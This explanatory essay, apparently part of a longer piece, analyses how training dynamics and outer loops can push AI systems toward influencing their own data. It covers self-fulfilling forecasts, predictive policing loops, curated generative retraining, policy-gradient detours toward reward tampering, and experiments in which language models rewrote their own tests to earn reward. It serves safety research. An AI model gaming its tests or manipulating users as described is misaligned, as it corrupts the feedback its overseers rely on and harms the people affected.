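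The slope of f at each fixed point explains this. At 10% the slope is 0.4, so each round shrinks a small error to 0.4 times its size. Errors also shrink at 90%, where the slope is 0.64. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so errors grow and the forecast moves away from 60%. An AI that published exactly 60% would be right, but real updates use a limited number of observed outcomes, so a few chance results would push the forecast to one side or the other.

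Treutlein and Hudson show that small gradient steps settle near a fixed point if the slope there is below 1. Full retraining settles only if the slope is also above −1. The difference matters for forecasts that people act against, such as traffic forecasts. Suppose the fixed point is 60% and the slope is −1.5. Full retraining from 65% goes to 52.5%, then 71%, then 43%, moving further from 60% each time. A rule that moves only a fifth of the way toward the observed frequency goes from 65% to 62.5% to 61.25% and settles at 60%.

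The fixed points of f are exactly the stable predictions. A prediction p is stable if it is a best report when the truth is held fixed at f(p). Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the only best report is then f(p), so p is stable exactly when p equals f(p).

Oesterheld and colleagues, like Treutlein and Hudson, prefer forecasters of this kind to ones that maximise their score, because they report honestly, which gives people better information for decisions, and because they don't search among the fixed points for the one that scores best. Under the quadratic score, honest forecasts at the fixed points of 10% and 90% earn 0.82 on average, while an honest 60% earns 0.52. A score-maximising forecaster would do better still by exaggerating. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the true probability is 94.6% and the expected score is 0.89, the highest available. An AI that maximised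 its score would therefore always cause the run, whereas one that only fits the outcomes causes it if its forecast starts above 60%.

That is a real but limited advantage. Both papers acknowledge that the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which fixed point the forecaster reaches. Nothing in the procedure favours the harmless one. Treutlein and Hudson consider such a forecaster safer if the only fixed point is safe, or if a randomly chosen fixed point would probably be safe. A slope below 1 everywhere rules out a second fixed point. They think it safest of all to ask only about things the forecast cannot influence.

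Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2023), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study which starting points lead to which end points. In one of their examples, forecasts of 0% and 100% are both stable, and both are local optima. Ordinary gradient steps, which ignore the forecast's influence, can end at either forecast, and so can steps that follow the full slope of the performative risk. With their response curve, the tipping point is about 23% for the ordinary steps and about 40% for the full-slope steps. Starting from a forecast of 30%, the ordinary steps therefore climb to 100%, while the full-slope steps fall to 0%.

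You can't tell from a forecaster's accuracy whether it has settled in the wrong place, because its forecasts are accurate at every fixed point. *When Predictions Shape Reality* discusses models that hospitals use to estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, as the model predicted. If the hospital retrains the model on its own records, those deaths confirm the estimate. To find out whether such patients could survive, the hospital would have to treat some of them despite the forecast.

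### Patrols that create their own evidence

A learner can also end up in the wrong place when it has no effect on the world, if it affects which parts of the world get recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends one officer each day to district A or district B. Software picks the district at random, with probabilities proportional to the number of incidents on each district's record. If the officer discovers a crime, it goes on that district's record. The goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

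The process works like drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a recorded incident, and its colour represents the district. The software draws a ball, and the officer visits that district. If the officer finds a crime there, the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour.

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, district A's eventual share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If it starts with ten of each, the share typically ends up about 11 percentage points away from the correct 50%. Whatever the current shares are, a day's patrols leave them unchanged on average, so nothing pulls the software toward the right answer. Early chance differences last because each district's record grows only when an officer goes there. An officer who chose a district each day by tossing a fair coin would eventually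 learn that the two have equal crime.

A small difference in crime rates has a large effect on where patrols go. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100% with probability one, although the correct share is about 52%. B's record grows slightly faster per visit, so B gets more visits, and those visits add more records.

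Police also receive reports from residents, and these arrive whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the mixture. Applied to the same two districts, and assuming that residents' reports match the true crime rates, it gives these long-run shares:

| Weight on crimes that officers discover | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6%, which is correct |
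| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

Reports can weaken the loop but never remove it, as Ensign and colleagues emphasise. For these two districts, though, giving half the weight to reports removes nearly all of the error. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people in both districts report crime equally readily, which Ensign and colleagues call generous. They also show that the software can learn the true rates if engineers change only which incidents they feed into it.

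The urn is a simplification, but Ensign and colleagues build on a simulation by Lum and Isaac that found the same pattern with commercial software. Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm of PredPol, a product used in Los Angeles and other American cities, to drug crime in Oakland. In the simulation, the algorithm repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated distribution of drug use. PredPol's inputs are recorded incidents, so it predicts where police will record crime, which may not be where crime happens.

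### Retraining on what users picked

Image generators have a similar loop, in which people choose which images are kept. Services such as Midjourney offer four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of images picked this way, and developers may train later generators on such data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what happens when this cycle of picking and training repeats.

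In their model, the generator produces K images and the user picks image x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much people like it. The next generator trains by maximum likelihood, meaning that it learns to reproduce the picked images as faithfully as possible. Nobody gives it the values of r or shows it the rejected images. When K is large, the new probability of each image is

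pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x) e^r(x)

Suppose a generator draws in two styles equally often, and users who compare one image of each choose the first style 60% of the time. With many images to choose from, each round multiplies the odds of the first style by 1.5. The first style's share is 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. With only two images per request, the share grows more slowly, reaching 55% after one round.

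Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round by an amount at least proportional to the variance of e^r. It stops rising only when all the images are equally well liked. By then the generator produces only the best-liked kinds of image it could make at the start, in their original proportions.

They also show that, for large K, t rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers use to train chatbots on people's judgments. That method maximises a reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, and here the penalty's weight is 1/t. The weight is 0.1 after ten rounds and keeps falling with further rounds.

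Copying data amounts to maximising a reward here because the data are the generator's own outputs after users have filtered them. An image that users pick twice as often as average makes up twice as large a share of the training data as it did of the generator's output. The average likelihood step is therefore E[H(x) ∇log p(x)], where the average is over everything the generator produces and H(x) is how often users pick x relative to the average image. This has the same form as a policy gradient with H as the reward. Although the training code contains no reward, the updates still reward images for being picked, but give no credit for changing what users like.

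An engineer can't tell what an update rewards from the loss function alone. A likelihood loss pushes an image generator toward what users prefer when the training data are the generator's own images, selected by users, but not when they are photographs the generator had no part in making. Users' choices can also reflect things other than quality, and retraining on the chosen images amplifies those too. When Ferbach and colleagues replaced the users with a classifier that favoured images it was confident about, the generator's output became biased.

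Adding real data in every round limits the effect. If half the training data in the two-style example always come from the original even split, the share of the first style settles at about 59% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when real data are mixed in this way, the output stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution, although the average of e^r remains above its starting value.

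Real data are a weaker defence when some users choose maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeats the loop on a standard set of small images in ten categories. With honest choices, the generator drifted toward aeroplanes, the category the simulated users liked best. When attackers made some of the choices, adding a limited amount of real data did not stop them from influencing the result.

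In these models the users' tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* instead lets tastes drift toward the output. Its algorithm chooses which real reference data to mix in, and how much, to steer the generator and its users to an acceptable equilibrium. Tests on image generators and on a small language model trained on news articles supported the method.

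## Can training push toward tampering when the best policy is harmless?

Updates that never reward influence can still lead to a harmful policy. Conversely, training can make tampering more common on the way to the policy with the highest recorded reward, even when that policy is harmless. This can happen because a policy-gradient step reinforces any action that gets more reward than the agent's current average, even if a much better action exists. An agent that is still bad at its task has a low average, so a tampering action with mediocre reward is reinforced until the average exceeds that reward.

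### A three-action example

In an illustrative example, an agent can do nothing, tamper with its feedback or do its task, for recorded rewards of 0, 5 and 10 respectively. The true value of tampering is −5, but the agent receives only the recorded reward. The best policy by either measure is to do the task every time.

The agent's policy is a softmax, the standard way of turning arbitrary numbers into probabilities. Each action a has an adjustable number θ(a), its logit, and its probability π(a) is proportional to e^θ(a). Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the expected step for such a policy as a change in each logit proportional to

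π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is the action's reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The agent starts with an average of 0.26:

| Action | Probability | Reward minus average | Expected change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.949 | −0.26 | −0.247 |
| Tamper | 0.050 | 4.74 | +0.237 |
| Do the task | 0.001 | 9.74 | +0.0097 |

The task beats the average by about twice as much as tampering does, but the agent tampers 50 times as often as it does the task, so the push toward tampering is about 24 times as strong. The α = 0.4 forecaster also had a push toward influence, but the fitting term always outweighed it, whereas here the full gradient points toward tampering.

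With exact expected steps and a learning rate of 0.1, training goes roughly like this:

| Updates | Do nothing | Tamper | Do the task | Average recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 25 | 50% | 50% | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 5% | 95% | 0.1% | 4.8 |
| 130 | 1% | 99% | 0.05% | 4.9 |
| 3,700 | 0.03% | 99.95% | 0.016% | 5.0 |
| 14,000 | about 0% | 50% | 50% | 7.5 |

The task's probability rises at first, because doing nothing becomes rarer, and then falls to about a sixth of its starting value as tampering takes over. The recorded average never falls, while the true average drops from −0.24 to nearly −5. In the first section's terms, the rule's update incentives are misaligned, but its convergence incentives are aligned when gradients are exact.

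Tampering gets a positive push until the average reward passes 5, at around update 7,000, when the task becomes more likely than doing nothing. Before then, the agent's occasional idleness holds the average slightly below 5. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) calls this self-trapping: actions worse than the dominant one pull the average down, which keeps the dominant action's reward above average. The task's push is tiny because it is proportional to the task's probability. The task needs about 13,000 updates to get back to 0.1%, then only about 1,000 more to reach 50%. If tampering had a recorded reward of 0, the task would reach 50% in under 600 updates.

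### How long the detour can last

Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that exact softmax policy gradients eventually reach the best action if every action has its own logit in every situation and training visits every situation. The shortfall in average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. But their upper bound on the shortfall also contains the factor 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. In the constructed example, c is about 0.00016, so this factor is about 40 million. The actual delay is much shorter than the bound allows, but still long.

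Small differences in a policy's starting probabilities can greatly change how long training takes. In one simulation, Mei and colleagues gave three actions rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% was close to the optimum after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

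For three actions, they also derive when the best action stops losing ground. Its probability, divided by the worst action's, must reach

(r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from best to worst. This threshold is 4 in their simulation and ½ in the tampering example. It rises as the gap between the best two rewards shrinks, so tampering that pays almost as well as honest work holds the policy longer than tampering that pays half as well.

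The wait is also longer when the best action is rare at the start. Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that, from some starting points, the wait is at least inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability, so making that action ten times rarer makes the minimum wait ten times longer. The delay can be exponential or worse when an agent has to act in many different situations, according to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023).

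Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, extend the analysis to incorrect rewards. They prove that an output with a mediocre reward can delay training arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. One of the errors they classify is a mediocre measured reward for an output whose true value is low, which describes tampering in the constructed example. They suggest that under-rewarding mediocre outputs can help, because it keeps the policy from concentrating on them.

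The guarantee that training eventually reaches the optimum depends on each output having its own logit. In a neural network, a change that makes one output more likely also affects others. Shang and colleagues model this by giving each output a list of features. They prove that training may never reach the best output if its features point away from those of the mediocre one. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that policies of this kind do reach the optimum when the features meet certain conditions. So even when the best policy is harmless, training a large network is not guaranteed to find it.

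Engineers can shorten the plateau by adding a bonus for keeping the policy random (entropy regularisation). Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that this speeds up convergence, but to a slightly different policy. In that policy, each action's probability is proportional to e^(r/τ), where τ is the strength of the bonus. With τ = 1, the example agent would keep tampering about 0.7% of the time unless the engineers later reduced the bonus.

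Mei and Osband's remedy gives less weight to actions that do worse than average, especially rare ones. This removes most of the self-trapping, and in their simulation the policy escaped much faster from the starting point that had previously taken 7,000 updates. But it would not prevent the detour in the constructed example, because tampering is better than average at the start. Even the strictest version of their rule, which ignores all worse-than-average actions, makes the first push toward tampering about 24 times as large as the first push toward the task. Their guarantee can also fail when situations share parameters, although the method still helped a small neural network learn to classify handwritten digits.

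### Locking in early

Real agents try an action and update on the reward they receive, rather than following the expected step. At the low point of the example, the agent does its task about once in 6,000 tries, so it might never do the task in a run of a few thousand updates.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary softmax rule, with sampled actions and noisy rewards, still converges to the best action with probability one at any constant learning rate, if no two actions have the same average reward. The rule changes the chosen action's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − π(a), which shrinks as the action becomes more likely. The policy therefore concentrates slowly enough that it never stops sampling the other actions. But the result is about the limit and doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

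Learning rules that converge faster can permanently lock in a bad action. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) analyse the natural policy gradient in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. This rule is an idealised relative of PPO, a common method for training language models. With exact gradients, it converges much faster than the ordinary policy gradient. With sampled actions, it has a positive chance of converging to any action, including the worst. The sampled version adds the reward divided by the action's probability to the chosen action's logit, so a rare action that earns any reward gets a very large boost.

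Under this rule, when the constructed agent does nothing, it gets a reward of 0 and its policy doesn't change. With the learning rate still at 0.1, its first act of tampering adds 0.1 × 5/0.05 = 10 to the logit for tampering, which raises the probability of tampering from 5% to 99.9%. Each further act adds about 0.5, and the chance that the agent ever tries anything else again is about 0.2%. Since the agent is 50 times as likely to tamper first as to do its task first, about 98% of runs end in permanent tampering, even though the task's reward is twice as large.

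Subtracting a baseline from each reward reduces this risk. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) explains that a low baseline leaves most rewards positive, so the agent reinforces whatever it happened to do, while a higher baseline makes it more likely to try other actions. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's average reward as the baseline can ensure that the natural policy gradient reaches the best action. In the constructed example, however, the first act of tampering would still raise the probability of tampering above 99%, so the baseline does little to prevent tampering during training.

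Even the ordinary rule can get stuck for a very long time if two actions have nearly equal rewards. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a case with two nearly equal good actions and many bad ones. Both good actions gain probability as the bad ones lose it, but chance puts one ahead, and that one may have nearly all the probability by the time the bad actions are gone. Avoiding this requires a learning rate no larger than roughly the square of the gap between the best two rewards. Lattimore proves this for a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm and believes, but does not prove, that the approximation is accurate. If tampering gave almost as much reward as the task, the same process could lead to either one, more or less at random.

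### Evidence from language models

The argument that training can temporarily push a model toward tampering is mostly mathematical, supported by simulations with a handful of actions. Experiments on language models support parts of the mechanism, but none of those described here shows the whole sequence, in which a model starts tampering and later stops because honest work brings more reward.

Shang and colleagues come closest to testing the plateau. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint the model satisfied, and the other gave a full point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. For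 some pairs of constraints, though, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The experiment didn't involve tampering, but half-correct answers had the same role as tampering in the constructed example.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied actual tampering. They trained two small language models on programming problems and gave them write access to the code that tested their answers, without prompting them to use it. A program earned half a point for compiling and three more for passing every test. From the first update, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new ones. After about 10 updates, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After about 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing them with print statements that always passed. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

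The models' tampering depended heavily on how often their honest work succeeded. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, while a version of Llama with a lower success rate did return. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models switched to tampering sooner. This fits the idea that an update favours whichever rewarded behaviour the model already produces often enough. But rewriting a test earned the same reward as a correct solution, so honest work was never the single best policy, and the experiment can't show whether the models would eventually have returned to it.

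An exploit that is rare at the start may never take hold. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two cases in which the scoring favoured an irrelevant feature, such as a polite closing tone, but the model did not learn to exploit it in a normal training run. The paper suggests that the model seldom produced these features in the first place, but leaves confirmation to future work. Repeated runs of one training recipe can also follow different paths, so *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when exploitation will begin, treats the starting time as a probability distribution. It also finds that the starting model alone is not enough to make the prediction.

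### When a temporary push has lasting effects

Training that would eventually lead to a harmless policy can still produce an agent that tampers if engineers stop it too soon. In the constructed example, any run that ends between about 50 and 13,000 updates produces an agent that tampers more than 90% of the time. The recorded reward is almost flat for most of that period, so engineers could easily conclude that training has finished.

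Tampering can also damage the feedback that would have corrected it. Suppose each act of tampering has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming the recorder, after which every action scores 5. Every reward then equals the average, so all the expected steps are zero and the agent keeps tampering. If the agent takes one action per update, the recorder will almost certainly jam before training comes to favor the task. The convergence theorems don't cover this case because they require each action's average reward to stay fixed. If the agent tampers by winning over its raters, their opinions may stay changed after it stops.

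A further danger arises when the agent is still learning what it should be rewarded for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer as its goal. Being a banker gives a reward of 10, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the agent's behaviour changes which reward function it can expect to learn. They show that an agent may even accept a guaranteed loss to rig the process. If the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right, it still asks her, because it ends up with 9 points instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father.

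A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the right reward function and the agent can only discover them. If the parents always agree, for example, it makes no difference whom the child asks. Unriggability is a weaker property that still allows manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays and rewards the program when that side wins. If the program can swap the rewards for a white win and a black win before the toss, each reward is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by swapping them, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

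Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a small grid world based on the career example. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. As long as the agent asked neither, it gave each career a 50% chance of being right, so its expected reward for collecting the banker's money was 4.9 points. It learned to take the money without asking. Under the correct reward function, this earned −0.1, while an agent with an uninfluenceable process earned 0.9.

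The proposed fix is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, after a person has had time to write one. The agent can put its own function in the envelope instead. If the instruction refers to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope gains the agent nothing.

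In the constructed example, an uninfluenceable process would keep a period of tampering from changing the goal that training is heading toward. It wouldn't prevent the tampering itself, because the rewards are fixed from the start and the early updates would still push toward tampering. It also has a practical drawback, because developers often want to correct a system's goals while it is running. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that lets people do this will almost certainly be riggable, so developers who want an uninfluenceable one have to work out a great deal in advance.

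## What changes when a second process selects among learners?

The learning rules described so far each update a single learner, but developers often train several versions of a system and keep the ones with the best results. This second process, the outer loop, can favour learners that change their data even when the learners' own updates don't reward doing so. Krueger and colleagues showed this by adding an outer loop to two very simple learners and to a simulated news recommender. The behaviour changed even though the losses and rewards stayed the same.

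### Population-based training

Their main outer loop was population-based training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that engineers usually choose before training. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Many learners train side by side with their ordinary learning rule for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
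2. The algorithm scores each learner.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including both their parameters and their hyperparameters.
4. It changes the hyperparameters slightly at random, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2. Training then resumes from step 1.

The score in step 2 can differ from the loss that the learners minimise, and it doesn't need to have a derivative. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models, the models took ordinary gradient steps while the algorithm selected among them by their BLEU scores, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

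Selection can favour learners that influence their data without computing a steering term. It only compares scores, and a learner's score reflects everything the learner has done to its environment. If a learner's earlier predictions made the present data easier to predict, it scores better, and the selection algorithm copies the parameters that produced those predictions.

Selection favors a manipulative learner only if that learner keeps the benefit for itself. If the whole population predicts one shared stream of data, a manipulative member makes the next prediction easier for every member and gains nothing on its rivals. Demski made this point, which led the commenter on *Partial Agency* to withdraw the argument about evolutionary algorithms. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, each learner has its own copy of the environment, so its rivals get none of the benefit.

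### A predictor that gives up accuracy now

The supervised test has no inputs. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, both with mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, and that of y₁ is either σ² or 0. The loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected loss at any single step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the variance of y₁ is 0 at the next step.

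Predicting just above 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the expected loss at the current step but lowers the expected loss at the next step by σ². A learner that always predicts zero has an expected loss of σ² + 1 per step, while one that always predicts just above 0.5 has an expected loss of about 1.25. Influencing the data therefore lowers the long-run loss whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

Gradient steps still pull the second prediction toward zero, however large σ² is. The prediction can exceed 0.5 only by chance, when a few high outcomes pull it up. If a learner moves its prediction a fifth of the way toward each new outcome, the prediction is above 0.5 about 7% of the time in the long run. A population of ten such learners contains at least one above 0.5 about half the time, and a population of 1,000 contains about 67.

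Krueger and colleagues scored each learner on its loss at the last step of the interval. A learner that predicted above 0.5 one step earlier tends to do well on this measure, so the algorithm copies it. Gradient steps then start to undo the effect. With the same step size, a prediction of 0.6 falls on average to 0.48 after one step and to 0.06 after ten. Selection can keep replacing the learners that drift back only if it is frequent. The algorithm also varies the learning rate, and copies with a low rate drift back more slowly.

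The results fit this account. Learners without an outer loop almost never acted on the incentive, but those in large populations with short intervals often did.

### An agent that should ignore tomorrow

The second test is a reinforcement learning problem based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent plays against its own previous action, and receives these rewards:

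| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by ½ at the current step and lowers it by 1 at the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½.

The agent learns with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and gets no credit for later rewards, so it should learn to defect. Krueger and colleagues count defection as passing the test, even though it earns less over time, because cooperation here represents giving up reward now to get better data later. A recommender would be making the same sacrifice if it gave up some clicks today to get more predictable readers tomorrow.

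Without an outer loop, the agents learned to defect. With population-based training, large populations and short intervals again led to high rates of cooperation. Evan Hubinger has published code for replicating parts of this experiment.

Cooperation persisted even when the algorithm selected after every step, so that each score covered only one reward. Later rewards then don't count directly toward the score, and at any single step a defector does better than a cooperator with the same history. But the agents' histories differ. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the last step, which raises its current reward.

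Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that don't learn on their own, so only the outer loop changes them. All five cooperate until agent 1 starts defecting. The table continues their example under the same rules until defection disappears. Agents 3 to 5 cooperate and earn 0 throughout.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, earns ½ | Cooperates, earns 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2 |
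| 2 | Defects, earns −½ | Defects, earns ½ | Agent 2 replaces agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, earns −½ | Defects, earns −½ | A cooperator replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, earns −1 | Defects, earns −½ | A cooperator replaces agent 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, earns 0 | Defects, earns −½ | A cooperator replaces agent 2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, earns 0 | Cooperates, earns −1 | A cooperator replaces agent 2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, earns 0 | Cooperates, earns 0 | All five cooperate again |

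A new defector still benefits from its earlier cooperation for one step, so it has the best score and the algorithm copies it to one other agent. After that, both defectors earn less than the cooperators, and the algorithm replaces them. The algorithm copies an agent's parameters but not its environment, so agent 2 still earns ½ at step 2, and agents that have just become cooperators earn −1 at steps 4 and 6.

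Population-based training could therefore produce cooperation either by rewarding behaviour over a longer period or by exploiting the correlation between an agent's present policy and its past actions. To separate these explanations, Krueger and colleagues tested algorithms that could do only one of these things. They replaced the outer loop with a second REINFORCE process that maximised the sum of rewards over the whole interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one step, as we would expect if the longer period was responsible. Q-learning with no outer loop, which can exploit only the correlation, also led to cooperation in some runs.

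These failures occurred under conditions that differ from typical uses of population-based training. Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 and made selections every 2,000 gradient steps for translation and every one to ten million steps of play for games. Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000 and made selections as often as every step. Longer intervals give the inner updates more time to remove a behaviour that they penalise, so the tests show that an outer loop can defeat myopia, but not that it usually does.

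### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to an earlier copy before the next round, so none benefits from its own earlier influence.

In the myopic test, a cooperator still gives up ½, but the gain of 1 goes to the next learner, which is a rival for selection. Cooperation also no longer indicates a good history, because a different learner took the previous action. In the supervised test, the learner that predicts above 0.5 incurs the 0.25 loss, and its successor avoids a loss of σ².

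Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level without an outer loop in both tests. The main exception was in the myopic test, where ten learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because in a small population with constant copying, the next learner to arrive is often a copy of the one that just left. A cooperator would then often be helping another cooperator.

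Because selection depends on relative scores, the remedy also gives defection a small extra advantage for hurting a competitor. With ten learners, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ and raises the average reward of its nine rivals by about 0.11, so the agent falls behind them by about 0.61. Defection is the desired behaviour in this test, but in another environment the same pressure could favour learners that leave things worse for whoever comes next. This pressure weakens as the population grows, since with 1,000 learners the harm to one rival barely changes the average.

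Demski has described a more serious version of this problem for predictors that share one world. A predictor gains nothing by making events easier for everyone to forecast, but it can gain by causing surprising events that only it can forecast.

### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens in a model of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

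1. A user arrives. Types with more loyalty to the site are more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses an article for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests, and the recommender takes a gradient step to predict such clicks better.
4. The loyalty of that type of user rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article.
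5. That type's interest in the top article's subject increases, relative to its other interests.

The fourth rule changes who visits the site, and the fifth changes what visitors like. Both rules are built in, so users drift under any recommender. The experiment tests whether an outer loop adds to the drift.

Every ten steps, the outer loop compared 20 recommenders and replaced the less accurate ones with copies of the more accurate ones. Any effect came from selecting parameters, because the loop didn't tune hyperparameters. Each recommender had its own copy of the user population, and all the copies started out identical. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with the outer loop and 20 without, using matching random seeds.

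The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the users were typically all of a single type.

More accurate recommenders might affect people more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the drift at equal levels of accuracy. Recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more drift than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals. Timing may also contribute to the lower drift below 60%, because a population that reaches a given accuracy sooner has had less time to change its users.

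This comparison supports the idea that selection favoured influence, but it doesn't isolate the mechanism as clearly as the two small tests do. Accuracy partly results from drift, since a site with one type of user is easier to predict. The findings also depend on the initial mix of users being roughly even and on that mix changing faster than individual interests do. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that if interests change too quickly, the recommender has to keep relearning its task, and selection has less chance to favour influence.

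Context swapping had no significant effect on drift here when combined with the outer loop, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning harder. There were 20 recommenders and only ten steps between selections, so none returned to the same users before the next selection. Swapping probably failed because the user populations became different from one another, so a recommender that had adapted to one group then had to serve another with different interests. A more basic obstacle for a real news site is that it has only one public, not 20 separate copies to swap between.

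### Hyperparameter search

Many developers use outer loops that are less powerful than population-based training. An ordinary hyperparameter search trains a model with one group of settings, records the result, and then tries another group. It can't copy parameters that happen to influence the data, and it usually acts only once per training run. Krueger and colleagues point out that these differences give the search less control over what the learner does, but they didn't test this.

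In the supervised test, tuning the learning rate alone would not produce the manipulation. The learner that moves a fifth of the way toward each outcome makes predictions for y₂ above 0.5 about 7% of the time, which reduces its loss by 0.07σ² per step on average. But the noise in its predictions adds about 0.11 to the loss on y₂ and 0.10σ² to the loss on y₁. The added loss exceeds the reduction at every learning rate, so a search based on long-run loss would choose the lowest rate available.

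The setting for how far ahead a learner gets credit for its actions could matter more. If a search can change that setting, and longer credit improves the score, the search can turn a myopic learner into one that isn't. Jaderberg and colleagues saw something similar in a harmless task, where agents had to remember the location of a goal in a maze. Population-based training gradually increased the number of steps over which each update traced the effects of the agent's actions, which helped the agents use their memory. In a system that serves people, the same change could give the learner credit for changing those people.

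An outer loop also has a limited horizon. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that population-based training is greedy, because it compares learners by their present scores and discards some that would have done better later. For example, it may lower the learning rate too early because doing so improves scores immediately. By the same reasoning, it would discard a learner whose influence on its users would raise its score only after the selection had been made.

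### A/B tests

Companies select among versions of a product with A/B tests, in which two random groups of users get different versions and engineers compare the results. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of these tests every day. Whether a test rewards a version for changing its users depends on how long the test lasts and whether each user stays with the same version.

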